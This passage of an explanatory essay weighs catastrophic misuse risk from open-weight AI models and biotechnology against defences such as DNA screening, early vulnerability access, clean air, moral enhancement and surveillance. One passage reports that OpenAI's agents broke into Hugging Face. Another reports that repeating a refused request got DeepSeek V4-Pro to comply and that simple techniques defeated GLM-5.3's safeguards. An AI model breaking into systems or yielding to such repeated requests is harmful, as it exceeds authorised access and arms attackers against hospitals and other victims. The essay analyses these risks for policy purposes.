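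The five months might not stay fixed either. Defenders can use the leading models to find software flaws, which might go twice as fast, but persuading thousands of hospitals to install the repairs probably wouldn't. Toner is pessimistic about a world in which several new kinds of misuse, economic disruption and a geopolitical crisis all arrive within a few years. She also notes that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which might leave no buffer.

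### Ways to lengthen the buffer

Developers can give defenders access to a model before everyone else. Anthropic did this for selected defenders with Mythos Preview, under the name Project Glasswing. By Anthropic's count, they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived. However, someone still has to repair each flaw, and users have to install the repair. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, when the fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers who act before users install it.

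Staged release also depends on choosing the right people. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that the company defended itself with a GLM model instead. Identity checks could reduce this problem by letting a company give verified defenders help that it refuses to strangers, but they would do little about insiders. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the sender was an army scientist who would have passed almost any check.

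The other measures become pointless if the weights are stolen, and protecting the weights is a reasonable precaution at any speed of progress. But neither secure storage nor staged release stops a competitor from reaching the same level and publishing its model, so these measures can at most keep the capability in few hands until a competitor does so.

Screening DNA orders remains useful after a model is public, because a person who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence normally still has to obtain the DNA, a physical bottleneck that software lacks. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Suppose that AI gave a million more people the knowledge to assemble a virus. If screening stopped 99 in 100 of them from getting the material, the effective increase in N would still be 10,000, instead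 of a million.

Screening of DNA orders is uneven. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to a framework under which institutions with federal research money were to buy only from suppliers that screen. The framework didn't cover private buyers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that May he told officials to revise or replace the framework. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary, so suppliers can decline to follow it. Screening that compares orders with known organisms also gives less protection against new ones. These gaps matter most for people who might gain dangerous capabilities through AI, because established scientists already have legitimate reasons to order DNA.

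The rules on models themselves have a similar gap. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly did not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (August 2026). The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, even if they publish the weights, though no law can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

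### The case for publishing

Many people think that open release is worth the risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) gives the best-known argument for this. As *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025) summarizes it, open models spread decision-making power more widely, reduce market concentration, increase innovation, speed up science and make AI more transparent. AISI worries about misuse but agrees that the benefits are real. Users can run an open model without sending private data to anyone, its maker can't withdraw it, and some safety research is impossible without the weights.

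Kapoor and colleagues also ask critics to show a marginal risk, meaning the extra danger from intentional misuse beyond what closed models and older tools such as web search already allow. A model that explains how to make a poison adds little if a library book explains it equally well. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the six steps of their test:

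1. State the threat precisely.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the risk that publishing the weights would add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found the evidence weak for several kinds of misuse, including automated searches for software flaws. They expected this to change as models and defences developed, and it has for cyber attacks. Criminals could already attack hospitals without AI. Developers of closed models can filter requests and ban customers, but AISI's testers met few obstacles from the safeguards in recent open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, repeating the request a few times was enough to get it to comply. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64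 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. This is fairly good evidence for the fourth step, but the fifth remains open because defenders can use the same models.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organization SaferAI, calls this overstated. He told The Next Web that hospitals can't adapt as fast as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week. Papadatos seems right about hospitals, at least for now. But Hugging Face's experience shows that restricting the best tools can also leave a victim without them.

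For biology, the test gives a less definite answer. If the marginal risk is small because novices can't do the laboratory work, it will grow as models get better at guiding them, and a developer can't take back weights it has already released. This is a good reason to leave a wider margin for error with open models than with closed ones, whose developers can add filters later.

The test also has a weakness when developers apply it one release at a time. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. It concluded that publication would add little risk. That may well have been true, but the next developer can measure its own model against gpt-oss. If each release raised the risk by 2 per cent over the one before, each would pass the test, but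 35 releases would double the risk. A fairer baseline would be the risk before the first of these releases.

The argument became a political dispute in July 2026. According to @IT, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models, and hinted at sanctions and at banning American firms from using Chinese models. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, published a letter against restrictions on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week. Google and OpenAI waited a day before signing. Anthropic, which has consistently argued that open-weight models lack adequate safeguards, did not join them.

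The two sides may disagree less than this suggests. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation want only to delay open releases of new capabilities by a year or two. Developers already wait longer than they used to. Meta published Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days to publish the largest version of Llama 3.1. RedMonk thinks developers' reasons for waiting are increasingly commercial.

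A delay of a year or two would be several times the present lag, and no single country could impose it. By Raschka's figures, the best open-weight model in December 2026 was Chinese and about three months behind, while the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The lag would therefore still have been about three months if American companies had released no open-weight models, and about six months if Chinese companies had released none.

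## Can defences arrive before the weapons?

Limiting a dangerous capability to a few users for a few months helps only if defenders can prepare in that time. That depends largely on the offence–defence balance, the ratio of what an attacker must spend to cause a given harm to what a defender must spend to prevent it. If an attacker needs $3 million to get past $1 million of protection, the balance favours defence by three to one.

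Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this ratio can move in one direction and then the other for the same weapon as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half of a border does little good because invaders can go round it, but doubling its length covers the whole border and may make the wall far more than twice as useful.

### Ten flaws in a program

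Garfinkel and Dafoe work this out for software. Suppose a program has ten security flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently and at random. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D,

expected number of usable flaws = A × (10 − D)/10

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can expect to use |
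|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides find only a few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so better tools for everyone help the attacker. Once each side finds more than half, the overlap grows quickly, and when the defender finds all ten, the attacker has none left to exploit. The computer scientist Eric Rescorla once argued that defenders gain little by looking for flaws, because attackers would rarely have found the same ones. In this model, his argument holds only when both sides make little effort.

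Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same reversal wherever four conditions hold. Full protection at any one point must stop an attack there, and enough spending must be able to fully protect every point. With less spending, the attacker must be able to find a gap. The attack as a whole must fail if it fails everywhere, but do real harm if it succeeds anywhere. Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting, on average two missiles in ten get through, and twenty in a hundred. The interceptors would get in each other's way long before there were enough of them to stop every missile, so the attacker keeps gaining as both sides buy more.

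The software model leaves out flaws that programmers add during the search. It also assumes that the defender's repairs take effect at once. If users install only half of the repairs before attackers strike, the expected number of usable flaws keeps rising as both sides search harder, and reaches five when they have found everything. That number eventually falls only if users install more than half of the repairs in time. Automated tools may tend to find the same flaws whoever runs them, which would help the defender by increasing the overlap between what the two sides find.

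Early access helps defenders by letting them find more flaws than attackers for a while. Suppose a system has ten flaws, each side independently finds two at random, and a new AI model raises that to five. If both sides get the model at once, the expected number of flaws that attackers find and defenders miss rises from 1.6 to 2.5. If only defenders get it, the number falls to 1.0. It stays at 1.0 when attackers get the model, as long as defenders by then have a newer one that finds eight.

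The defenders in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had a lead of this kind in 2026. They found at least 10,000 vulnerabilities, which is a substantial achievement, but nobody knows how many remain, so the count doesn't show how far along the curve they got. It also doesn't show how many repairs reached users. Attackers can now use an open-weight model to turn published repairs into attacks, so installing repairs quickly may matter at least as much as finding flaws. No public figures seem to show whether early access reduced successful attacks.

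### Bodies are harder to repair

A software company can often write a repair within weeks, copy it at almost no cost, and send it to millions of computers overnight. The repair doesn't reach some machines, such as old hospital equipment that is hard to take out of service. A vaccine, by contrast, has to be given to each person separately, while the pathogen copies itself without further effort from the attacker.

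Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to later work, and applying their conditions to pathogens gives a mixed result. Defenders can't vaccinate everyone in advance against a virus that nobody has seen. However, clean air and good masks work against almost anything that spreads through the air, and they don't have to stop every infection, because an outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would otherwise infect four, air cleaning that halved transmission would reduce the average to two. If 60 per cent of people then took precautions that fully protected them, the average would fall to 0.8 and the outbreak would die out.

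These differences also affect whether scientists should publish. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication helps attackers most if they are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A well-funded state laboratory may already know it, and a person with no training may be unable to use it. Publication helps defenders if they didn't already have the knowledge and if there is a remedy that can be distributed cheaply.

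By this standard, publishing a software flaw is often reasonable once the maker has had time to prepare a repair. Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Some viruses are worse still, such as HIV, for which scientists have no vaccine after decades of trying. The worst case is nuclear engineering, because a centrifuge blueprint helps someone make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively place much AI research nearer to these cases than to software flaws. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

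Researchers sometimes defend a risky publication by saying that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest they ask instead what they would want the whole field to do. This avoids a problem with judging open-weight models one release at a time, which is that developers can always point to the previous release to justify their own.

### Changing the order

The principle of differential technological development applies the same thinking to research, and it doesn't require preventing any invention for ever. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg discusses Bostrom's conjecture that if science continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology allows. Even if that is true, the order in which they obtain them isn't fixed. Sandberg sees no strong reason why people had to cross the oceans before they invented vaccines,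 and the opposite order would have prevented massive epidemics in the Americas.

A defence that arrives before the weapon removes the danger even though the weapon still arrives, as in the earlier example of the pandemic weapon. If the defence can't come first, Bostrom wants the gap between the two to be as short as possible, so that other precautions or luck may be enough to get through it. He adds that if civilization is gradually getting better at handling dangerous inventions, the most dangerous ones should come late.

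The principle can't solve the problem if destruction still has the advantage over defence at technological maturity, when people have developed nearly everything that can be developed. There would be no adequate defence to develop sooner. Slowing the weapon would still protect people who lived before it arrived, but afterwards the hazard rate would stay above zero and cumulative risk would grow without limit. Nuclear explosions may be an example, since no known technology protects a city from one.

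Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, extend the principle from single inventions to whole portfolios of technology. Their precedent is climate policy, in which governments supported low-emission energy to reduce the harm from fossil fuels. Protective technologies can work in several ways:

- Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself. Nuclear weapons, for instance, have locks that open only with a code.
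- Defensive technologies leave it as it is and limit the damage, as seat belts do.
- Substitutes do the same job with less risk. Some researchers want to vaccinate wild animals with a virus that spreads by itself, and a vaccine that did not spread could replace it.

Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that foreseeing a technology's effects and changing its timing are both "sometimes viable".

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also proposes speeding up technologies that protect people, but only those that do not give more power to central authorities. The d/acc research group traces this proposal to a blog post of November 2023. In Buterin (2025), *d/acc*, the d stands for decentralized, democratic, differential and defensive. He argues that free societies do best when defence is easy, because otherwise people turn to a strong protector who may never give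 up power. He also thinks central authorities are often a source of danger, and notes that governments paid for the research that may have started the Covid pandemic. He pictures an outbreak in 2042 that ends within two months because buildings filter their air and about 60 per cent of people wear masks or stay at home when cheap detectors find the virus.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who expect very powerful AI within a few years. They argued that these defences might take decades to build, so someone also has to slow the dangerous technologies. Buterin's preferred response is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe. That would give hospitals and power companies a reason to fix security flaws. If something stronger were needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power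 by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. One way to do this would be to build industrial AI chips that run only if three international bodies sign a permission each week.

The idea has had some practical influence. According to 80,000 Hours, the start-up investor Entrepreneur First launched a programme for companies that build defensive technology.

### Delay, detect, defend

Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend* proposes both slowing pandemic threats and preparing for them. To delay attackers, he wants scientists to stop looking for viruses that could start pandemics, DNA suppliers to screen every order, and laboratories to be liable for catastrophic accidents and misuse. In May 2025 the Trump administration paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more transmissible or deadlier. The pause removed one source of dangerous discoveries but did not stop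 private or foreign laboratories.

Detection matters most for a virus that spreads widely before anyone falls seriously ill, as HIV did. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw, Esvelt and colleagues, 2023) calls this a stealth pandemic. It contrasts this with a wildfire pandemic, which everyone notices but which spreads too fast for a normal response. Untargeted sequencing could reveal a stealth pandemic. Laboratories read all the genetic material in sewage samples, rather than testing only for known viruses, and look for any sequence that is becoming more common.

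A new virus would be hard to find because it would make up very little of the sample. If one fragment in ten million came from it, a laboratory would have to read a billion fragments to see it about a hundred times. At $2 per billion genetic letters, roughly the price that the manufacturer Illumina advertised for its newest machines in 2022, reading them would cost about $600 per sample, before staff and preparation. The method is therefore affordable for a network of cities, but not yet for every town.

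A programme that tests volunteers at American airports has shown how much time early detection can gain. In the winter of 2021–22 it found one subvariant of Omicron 7 days before anyone else reported it in the United States, and another 43 days before. But it was looking for variants of a known virus. British hospitals have begun using untargeted sequencing on patients with severe chest infections, with results in about six hours. In late 2024 the health service announced that it would expand this to up to 30 sites. This could identify a new disease quickly once people reached hospital, but that would be too late for a stealth pandemic.

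Detecting an outbreak protects people only if they can then act on it. Vaccines were the main defence against Covid, and Britain authorized the first fully tested one 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Some of the delay was administrative. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after its trial results came out. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, now aims for 100 days. In August 2025, however, the US health department began to wind down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the fastest kind to redesign.

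Even a vaccine ready in 100 days could come too late. In the first Omicron wave, the share of Americans with antibodies from a past infection rose from about 34 to 58 per cent between December 2021 and February 2022, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Suppose an attacker infects a hundred people and the number of cases doubles every four days. After 100 days, cases would have doubled 25 times and could in principle exceed three billion. If masks and clean air lengthened the doubling time to ten days, there would be only about 100,000 cases when the vaccine was ready. Physical defences and fast vaccines therefore work much better together than either does alone.

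Esvelt puts protective equipment for essential workers first, because society could survive a very deadly pandemic if those workers kept food, water and power running. Under American safety rules, a well-fitted half-face respirator is rated to cut the wearer's exposure to a tenth, and some powered hoods are rated to cut it much further. A reusable rubber respirator costs about $30, so equipping 50 million workers would cost about $1.5 billion, plus filters and storage. The stockpile has to exist before the attack, because factories could not make that many respirators in weeks.

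People also have to wear the equipment. In a large trial in Bangladesh, Abaluck and colleagues (2022) promoted masks in villages and raised the share of people who wore them properly from 13 to 42 per cent. In villages that received surgical masks, confirmed symptomatic Covid fell by about 11 per cent. Those masks protect much less than respirators, and more than half of the villagers did not wear them properly. Workers facing a virus that killed a third of the people it infected would presumably be more careful.

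Germicidal light protects people without any effort on their part. Far-UVC is ultraviolet light whose wavelength is so short that it barely penetrates skin or the surface of the eye, but it still damages airborne microbes. Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that it cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98 per cent, even while a machine kept releasing more. Buonanno and colleagues (2024) measured a similar reduction in an airborne mouse virus in a room where people were working. Lamps cost from several hundred to a few thousand dollars each. They also produce some ozone, so rooms still need ventilation.

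Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tested germicidal ultraviolet fittings, which disinfect the air, in the shared areas of four Australian care homes. The rate of respiratory infection was 9 per cent lower with the fittings, a difference that could be due to chance, although a further analysis suggested a real reduction of about 12 per cent. Residents can still infect one another in places without the fittings, so the result suggests that partial coverage may have only a limited effect. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if most indoor air were treated.

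### Can anyone tell protection from danger in advance?

All of this assumes that people can recognize a protective technology early enough to favour it, which they may not be able to do. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied how to make surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers used his book to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg, who tells this story, also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that few people know what a technology will do while it is still young enough to steer easily.

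Sandberg answers that foresight is generally unreliable but works in some kinds of case. Physicists knew long before anyone built nuclear weapons that they would be more destructive than ordinary ones, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. The risk of making a virus more transmissible is also obvious. Foresight is easier, too, when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, because people can watch its early effects. Bostrom likewise thinks some choices are obvious. He advises against working on laser methods of enriching uranium, which would make bomb material easier to produce, and recommends better monitoring of disease outbreaks.

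A harder problem is that protective and dangerous technologies may depend on the same tools. Cheap DNA synthesis speeds up vaccine research and the assembly of viruses, so slowing it would delay both. Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a program that detects machine-written news. When its makers used it to filter out the articles it recognized, the remaining ones were harder to detect. An attacker with access to DNA screening software could similarly test which orders get through.

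The objection is therefore strongest against general-purpose tools and defences that recognize a particular threat. It is very weak against masks, ventilation and germicidal lamps, because no one could use them to make a pathogen. At worst, an attacker could wear a respirator for personal protection, but that harm is small compared with the benefit of protecting everyone else. *Beyond Defensive Technology* suggests deliberately looking for technologies that work only when used for defence.

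*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues from the study of war that technologies have no built-in balance between offence and defence, that defences such as anti-missile systems can make war more likely, and that peace comes from statecraft. This is a good argument about states, because a state that feels protected may be more willing to attack, and its rival may attack before the defences are finished. It applies much less to someone who wants to start a pandemic, since cleaning the air in schools gives nobody a reason to attack first. The essay makes a partial exception for AI and especially biotechnology.

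Others find reassurance in history, because death rates in conflict show no clear long-run trend despite centuries of new weapons. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that these rates do not measure the balance between offence and defence, because they also depend on how often people fight. Past death rates also give no evidence about a weapon that no individual has yet had.

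People who know which technology they want first must also be able to change the timing. Sandberg's survey of bans suggests that slowing a technology works best if it needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority can decide. Bans tend to fail on things that people can make cheaply in small, hidden workshops, and a weapon for individuals would be most dangerous if it could be made that way. Speeding up a defence is often easier. Governments and buyers sped up solar power by supporting panels while they were still expensive, which helped the price fall by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped doubled.

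Defence also benefits from disagreement among experts, because a promising defence can go ahead if just one of a hundred funders backs it. The same disagreement is harmful when a hundred laboratories each decide separately whether to publish details of a dangerous virus, because the details become public if just one laboratory is too optimistic about the risk. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse.

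Physical defences may still fall behind if AI speeds up research unevenly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the largest gains in fields that rely on reasoning and simulation, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive. Designing a virus on a computer could therefore speed up more than testing vaccines or refitting buildings. If Montague is right that making a new pathogen also takes slow real-world experiments, attackers face a similar limit. But someone who copies a virus that scientists have already identified does not face that limit, while defenders would still have to manufacture the respirators and install the lamps. Neither requires a new discovery, so governments could start before anyone knows which virus to expect.

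## Can dangerous people be changed, or stopped in time?

Respirators and clean air protect people whoever the attacker is. Governments could also try to make fewer people want to kill, or catch plotters before they act. In the hazard rate formula, the first would lower q, the share of able people who try in a given year, and the second would lower s, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

### Morality before more science

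The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the case for changing people in 2008 and developed it in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They think that human moral feelings evolved for life in small groups with simple tools, and have improved far more slowly than technology. Their remedy is moral bioenhancement, which means using drugs, genetic changes or other biological methods to make people more altruistic and more just. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their argument before attacking it. It has five steps:

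1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. As science progresses, small groups and even individuals become able to harm millions. Cognitive enhancement (drugs or genetic changes that make people cleverer) would speed this up.
3. In a population as large as the Earth's, some people are bound to want to do such harm, unless humanity is extensively morally enhanced.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and probably won't be soon.
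5. Until it is, scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the danger.

Harris finds it absurd to claim that harming people is easier than helping them. His example is Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who helped overpower a man trying to blow up an airliner in December 2009, and who probably saved all 290 people on board within minutes. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that Schuringa could save those people only because somebody had put them in danger. Most drivers could kill several people on any day they chose, but will never get the chance to save as many. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if one card is removed. Spreading an infection also takes much less knowledge than eradicating one. The campaign that eradicated smallpox ran for ten years and had to reach every country.

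They seem right about the opportunities open to one person. But nearly everyone wants to prevent mass killing, and defenders can pool their efforts, as they did against smallpox, so attackers don't necessarily have the advantage overall.

The conclusion holds only until moral enhancement works. The dangerous period begins when individuals get the means to cause mass harm and ends when almost nobody would use them. On this view, science that brings the weapons sooner without also bringing moral enhancement sooner makes that period longer.

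Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, objects that making people more altruistic by biological means would itself require a great deal more research, which cleverer researchers would presumably complete sooner. Slowing science would therefore delay this remedy as well as the weapons. She adds that Persson and Savulescu undervalue what science offers when they compare further progress to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain. She replies that the gain looks small only to people who already live well, and that cleverer scientists might save humanity from another danger, such as climate change.

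Fenton's objection is strongest if research on moral enhancement speeds up as much as weapons research. If individuals would otherwise have a weapon in ten years, and an effective moral enhancement would be discovered in twenty and take another twenty to test and give to everyone, the dangerous period would last thirty years. At a hazard rate of 2 per cent a year, the cumulative risk would be 0.6. If cognitive enhancement doubled the speed of all research but not of testing and distribution, the period would shrink to twenty-five years and the risk to 0.5. If it sped up only the weapon, the period would grow to thirty-five years and the risk to 0.7. These figures are invented, and they support Fenton only modestly, when both kinds of research speed up equally.

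Persson and Savulescu largely accept Fenton's point about dependence. They deny ever recommending a halt to cognitive enhancement, and say it would hardly be coherent to hold back research that might be needed to find the remedy in time. They want some of that research directed towards morality. But they also went further in their reply to her, *The turn for ultimate harm* (2011), than they had in 2008. They speculated that technological development has been for the worse, all things considered, since about the middle of the twentieth century, when technology first made it possible to end all worthwhile life on Earth, as long as people can't handle such means responsibly.

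These two positions are compatible, but together they say little about how fast science should go. They support differential technological development, with moral enhancement as the protective technology. Even that may separate moral from cognitive enhancement too neatly. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) argues that the two can't be cleanly separated, because thinking well already requires certain moral goods.

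### Freedom, reasoning and the people who would refuse

Harris worries mainly about freedom. He quotes the God of Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argues that nobody deserves credit for doing good if doing wrong was impossible.

Persson and Savulescu reply to Harris that a drug that makes people do what they think is right more often would not take away their freedom, on either of two views of what freedom requires. If people can be free even when earlier causes fully determine what they do, someone who takes the drug is as free as someone who is naturally good. If freedom instead requires that nothing fully determines a choice, no drug can fully determine it either, so people remain free to do wrong. This is a reasonable reply, but the second part is awkward for their own purpose. If enhanced people can still choose mass murder,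 some of them might, and one may be enough with a pathogen that needs only a single release.

Harris also thinks moral improvement comes mostly from reasoning and education. Racism, for example, usually rests in his view on false beliefs that evidence can correct. He credits education, public disapproval and law with reducing it greatly over the past century. He doubts that any drug could weaken hatred of an innocent group without also weakening the horror people rightly feel at torture.

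In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) reply that people often know what is right and fail to do it. Someone may sincerely believe that they ought to help the poor and still not care enough to give anything. Persson and Savulescu say that greater sympathy would not bypass reasoning, because they mean a stronger response to good reasons for sympathy. Harris (2016) answers in *Moral Blindness* that making people more motivated to be moral is different from ensuring that their morality improves.

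That distinction matters a great deal for mass harm, because stronger moral motivation could make some dangerous people more determined. A negative utilitarian bent on ending all life would have plenty of sympathy, and the founders of RISE thought they were acting for the sake of nature. Such people lack good judgement, which supports Harris's view, although argument doesn't reliably improve judgement either. The extra sympathy that Persson and Savulescu propose would be more relevant to a lonely killer who feels nothing for his victims.

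There is little evidence that anyone could produce the right change. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* reports that stimulation affects particular capacities, so it changes only some moral behaviour, and not always in the desired direction. More empathy might make people kinder to their own group but also lead them to retaliate more harshly against outsiders. Persson and Savulescu admit that finding usable techniques could well take too long. Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, found no consensus on any relevant aspect of the idea.

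Even a drug that worked would have to reach the right people. Someone planning a massacre is unlikely to volunteer, which is presumably one reason Persson and Savulescu concluded in 2008 that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory. *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to* (Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, 2014) points out that the programme would have to be designed and run by people with the same moral defects it was meant to correct. A government would also have to find everyone who refused the drug. If it could do that reliably, it could probably find many of the plotters too, and would need the drug much less.

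### What halving the residual would achieve

Bostrom expects little from changing motives for a different reason. He thinks halving the apocalyptic residual, the few people willing to destroy civilization, would plausibly remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities.

Halving the number of attackers would not halve the risk, Bostrom argues, because nobody knows how destructive a new weapon will be. If some technology let an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks it might be roughly as likely to let them kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion, or everyone. The number of attackers needed to reach his threshold for devastation, about 1.2 billion deaths, therefore varies enormously.

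| Deaths each attacker can cause | Attackers needed for devastation |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 |
| 10 million | 120 |
| 100 million | 12 |
| 1 billion | 2 |
| Everyone | 1 |

If 2,000 people would use such a weapon, they would cause devastation in every row of the table. Reducing that number to 1,000 would prevent devastation only in the top row, and reducing it from 10,000 to 5,000 would not change the outcome in any row.

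Bostrom gives only the result, but a short calculation produces it. Let R be the size of the residual and K the number of attackers that devastation requires. Halving R prevents devastation only if K lies between R/2 and R. On a scale that counts factors of ten, that interval has a width of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. If K is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale across six factors of ten, from one attacker to a million, the chance that it falls in the interval is

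0.30 / 6 = 5 per cent

Across three factors of ten, from one attacker to a thousand, it is 0.30/3, or 10 per cent.

The result depends on the initial size of the residual. In a Type-1 vulnerability, by definition, the existing residual is enough to cause devastation, so the relevant values of K range from one to R. A residual of a million gives 5 per cent and a residual of a thousand gives 10 per cent, but a residual of only five people would give 0.30/0.70, or about 43 per cent. Kallenborn and Ackerman's guess of "at least a handful" is compatible with a number that small.

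Bostrom also assumes that everyone in the residual gets the weapon and uses it successfully. At present hardly anyone has the means, and most attempts fail. In the earlier example with 30,000 able people, the expected number of successes was 0.003 a year, and halving the number who try would halve the risk. In the example with 30 million, the same change would only reduce the yearly risk from 95 to 78 per cent. Changing people's motives therefore cuts the risk by a much larger proportion while the weapons are still hard to make.

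### Watching everyone

Persson and Savulescu also imagine a computer, the God Machine, that reads every mind and changes a person's decision whenever they are about to murder, torture or rape. It leaves lesser wrongs such as petty theft alone. They accept that the machine takes away some freedom but think that preventing such acts justifies the loss. Harris calls it horrific and asks how anyone could regulate or challenge it. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review its rules, though the machine would stop the assembly from legalizing the killing of innocent people. They don't expect such a machine in the foreseeable future, if ever, and they don't count it as moral enhancement, because nobody's motives improve.

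Bostrom describes a surveillance system closer to existing technology. He argues that threats of punishment can't deter the apocalyptic residual, so if the materials for a weapon are everywhere, the state must be able to stop people while they are still preparing. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. He calls it a "freedom tag" and says the Orwellian name is intentional. AI software analyzes the recordings as they arrive and sends any that show suspicious activity to an official, who can question the wearer or dispatch a police unit or a drone. The system blurs intimate body parts, and software and supervisors monitor the officials for abuse.

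He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the whole world could be under continuous watch for less than 1 per cent of world output, or about $1.1 trillion for eight billion people. He doesn't estimate what the system would really cost, but he thinks that at $140 per person it would plausibly pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

Accuracy could be a bigger problem than price. Suppose that one person in a million, or 8,000 people, were plotting an attack, and that the software caught 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging one innocent person in a thousand each year. It would flag about eight million innocent people, roughly a thousand for every plotter, and still miss 80 plotters. Civilization might survive the catastrophe of 80 bombs in the easy nukes scenario, but in bio-doom one missed plotter could be enough to destroy it, so the system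 would have to be almost perfect.

A false alarm might bring an innocent person only the nuisance of a phone call, but Bostrom also discusses locking people up in advance. He thinks that if a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The hypothetical software above would have to cut its false accusations by 90% to reach even that ratio.

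Bostrom notes that the system would take many years to build, while the warning could be as short as hours or days, for instance if a blogger explained how to turn a newly published result into a weapon. He therefore considers building the capacity for intense surveillance in advance and leaving it mostly unused. Every country would need it, because a plotter could work in any country that refused, so his argument for policing is also an argument for stronger global governance.

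By contrast, ordinary policing is valuable when few attempts are likely, because police who stop half of them cut the risk by about half without watching everyone. The case for total surveillance depends on whether a Type-1 vulnerability already exists or is close. Bostrom himself says the strength of his reason for it is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

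### The danger from the state

Bostrom does not judge whether the world should build such a system, all things considered, and he warns that his brief treatment of the objections does not mean they are weak. He notes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid to be unusual. A world government could also be taken over by a bad ideology and never allow the experiments that would show the ideology's flaws.

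The economist Bryan Caplan made the last of these objections in detail in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Past totalitarian states softened or collapsed partly because a dead leader's successors had different ideas, and partly because people could see that life was better abroad. Better surveillance would make dissent harder, and a single world government would leave no other countries to compare with. Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if the number falls to one.

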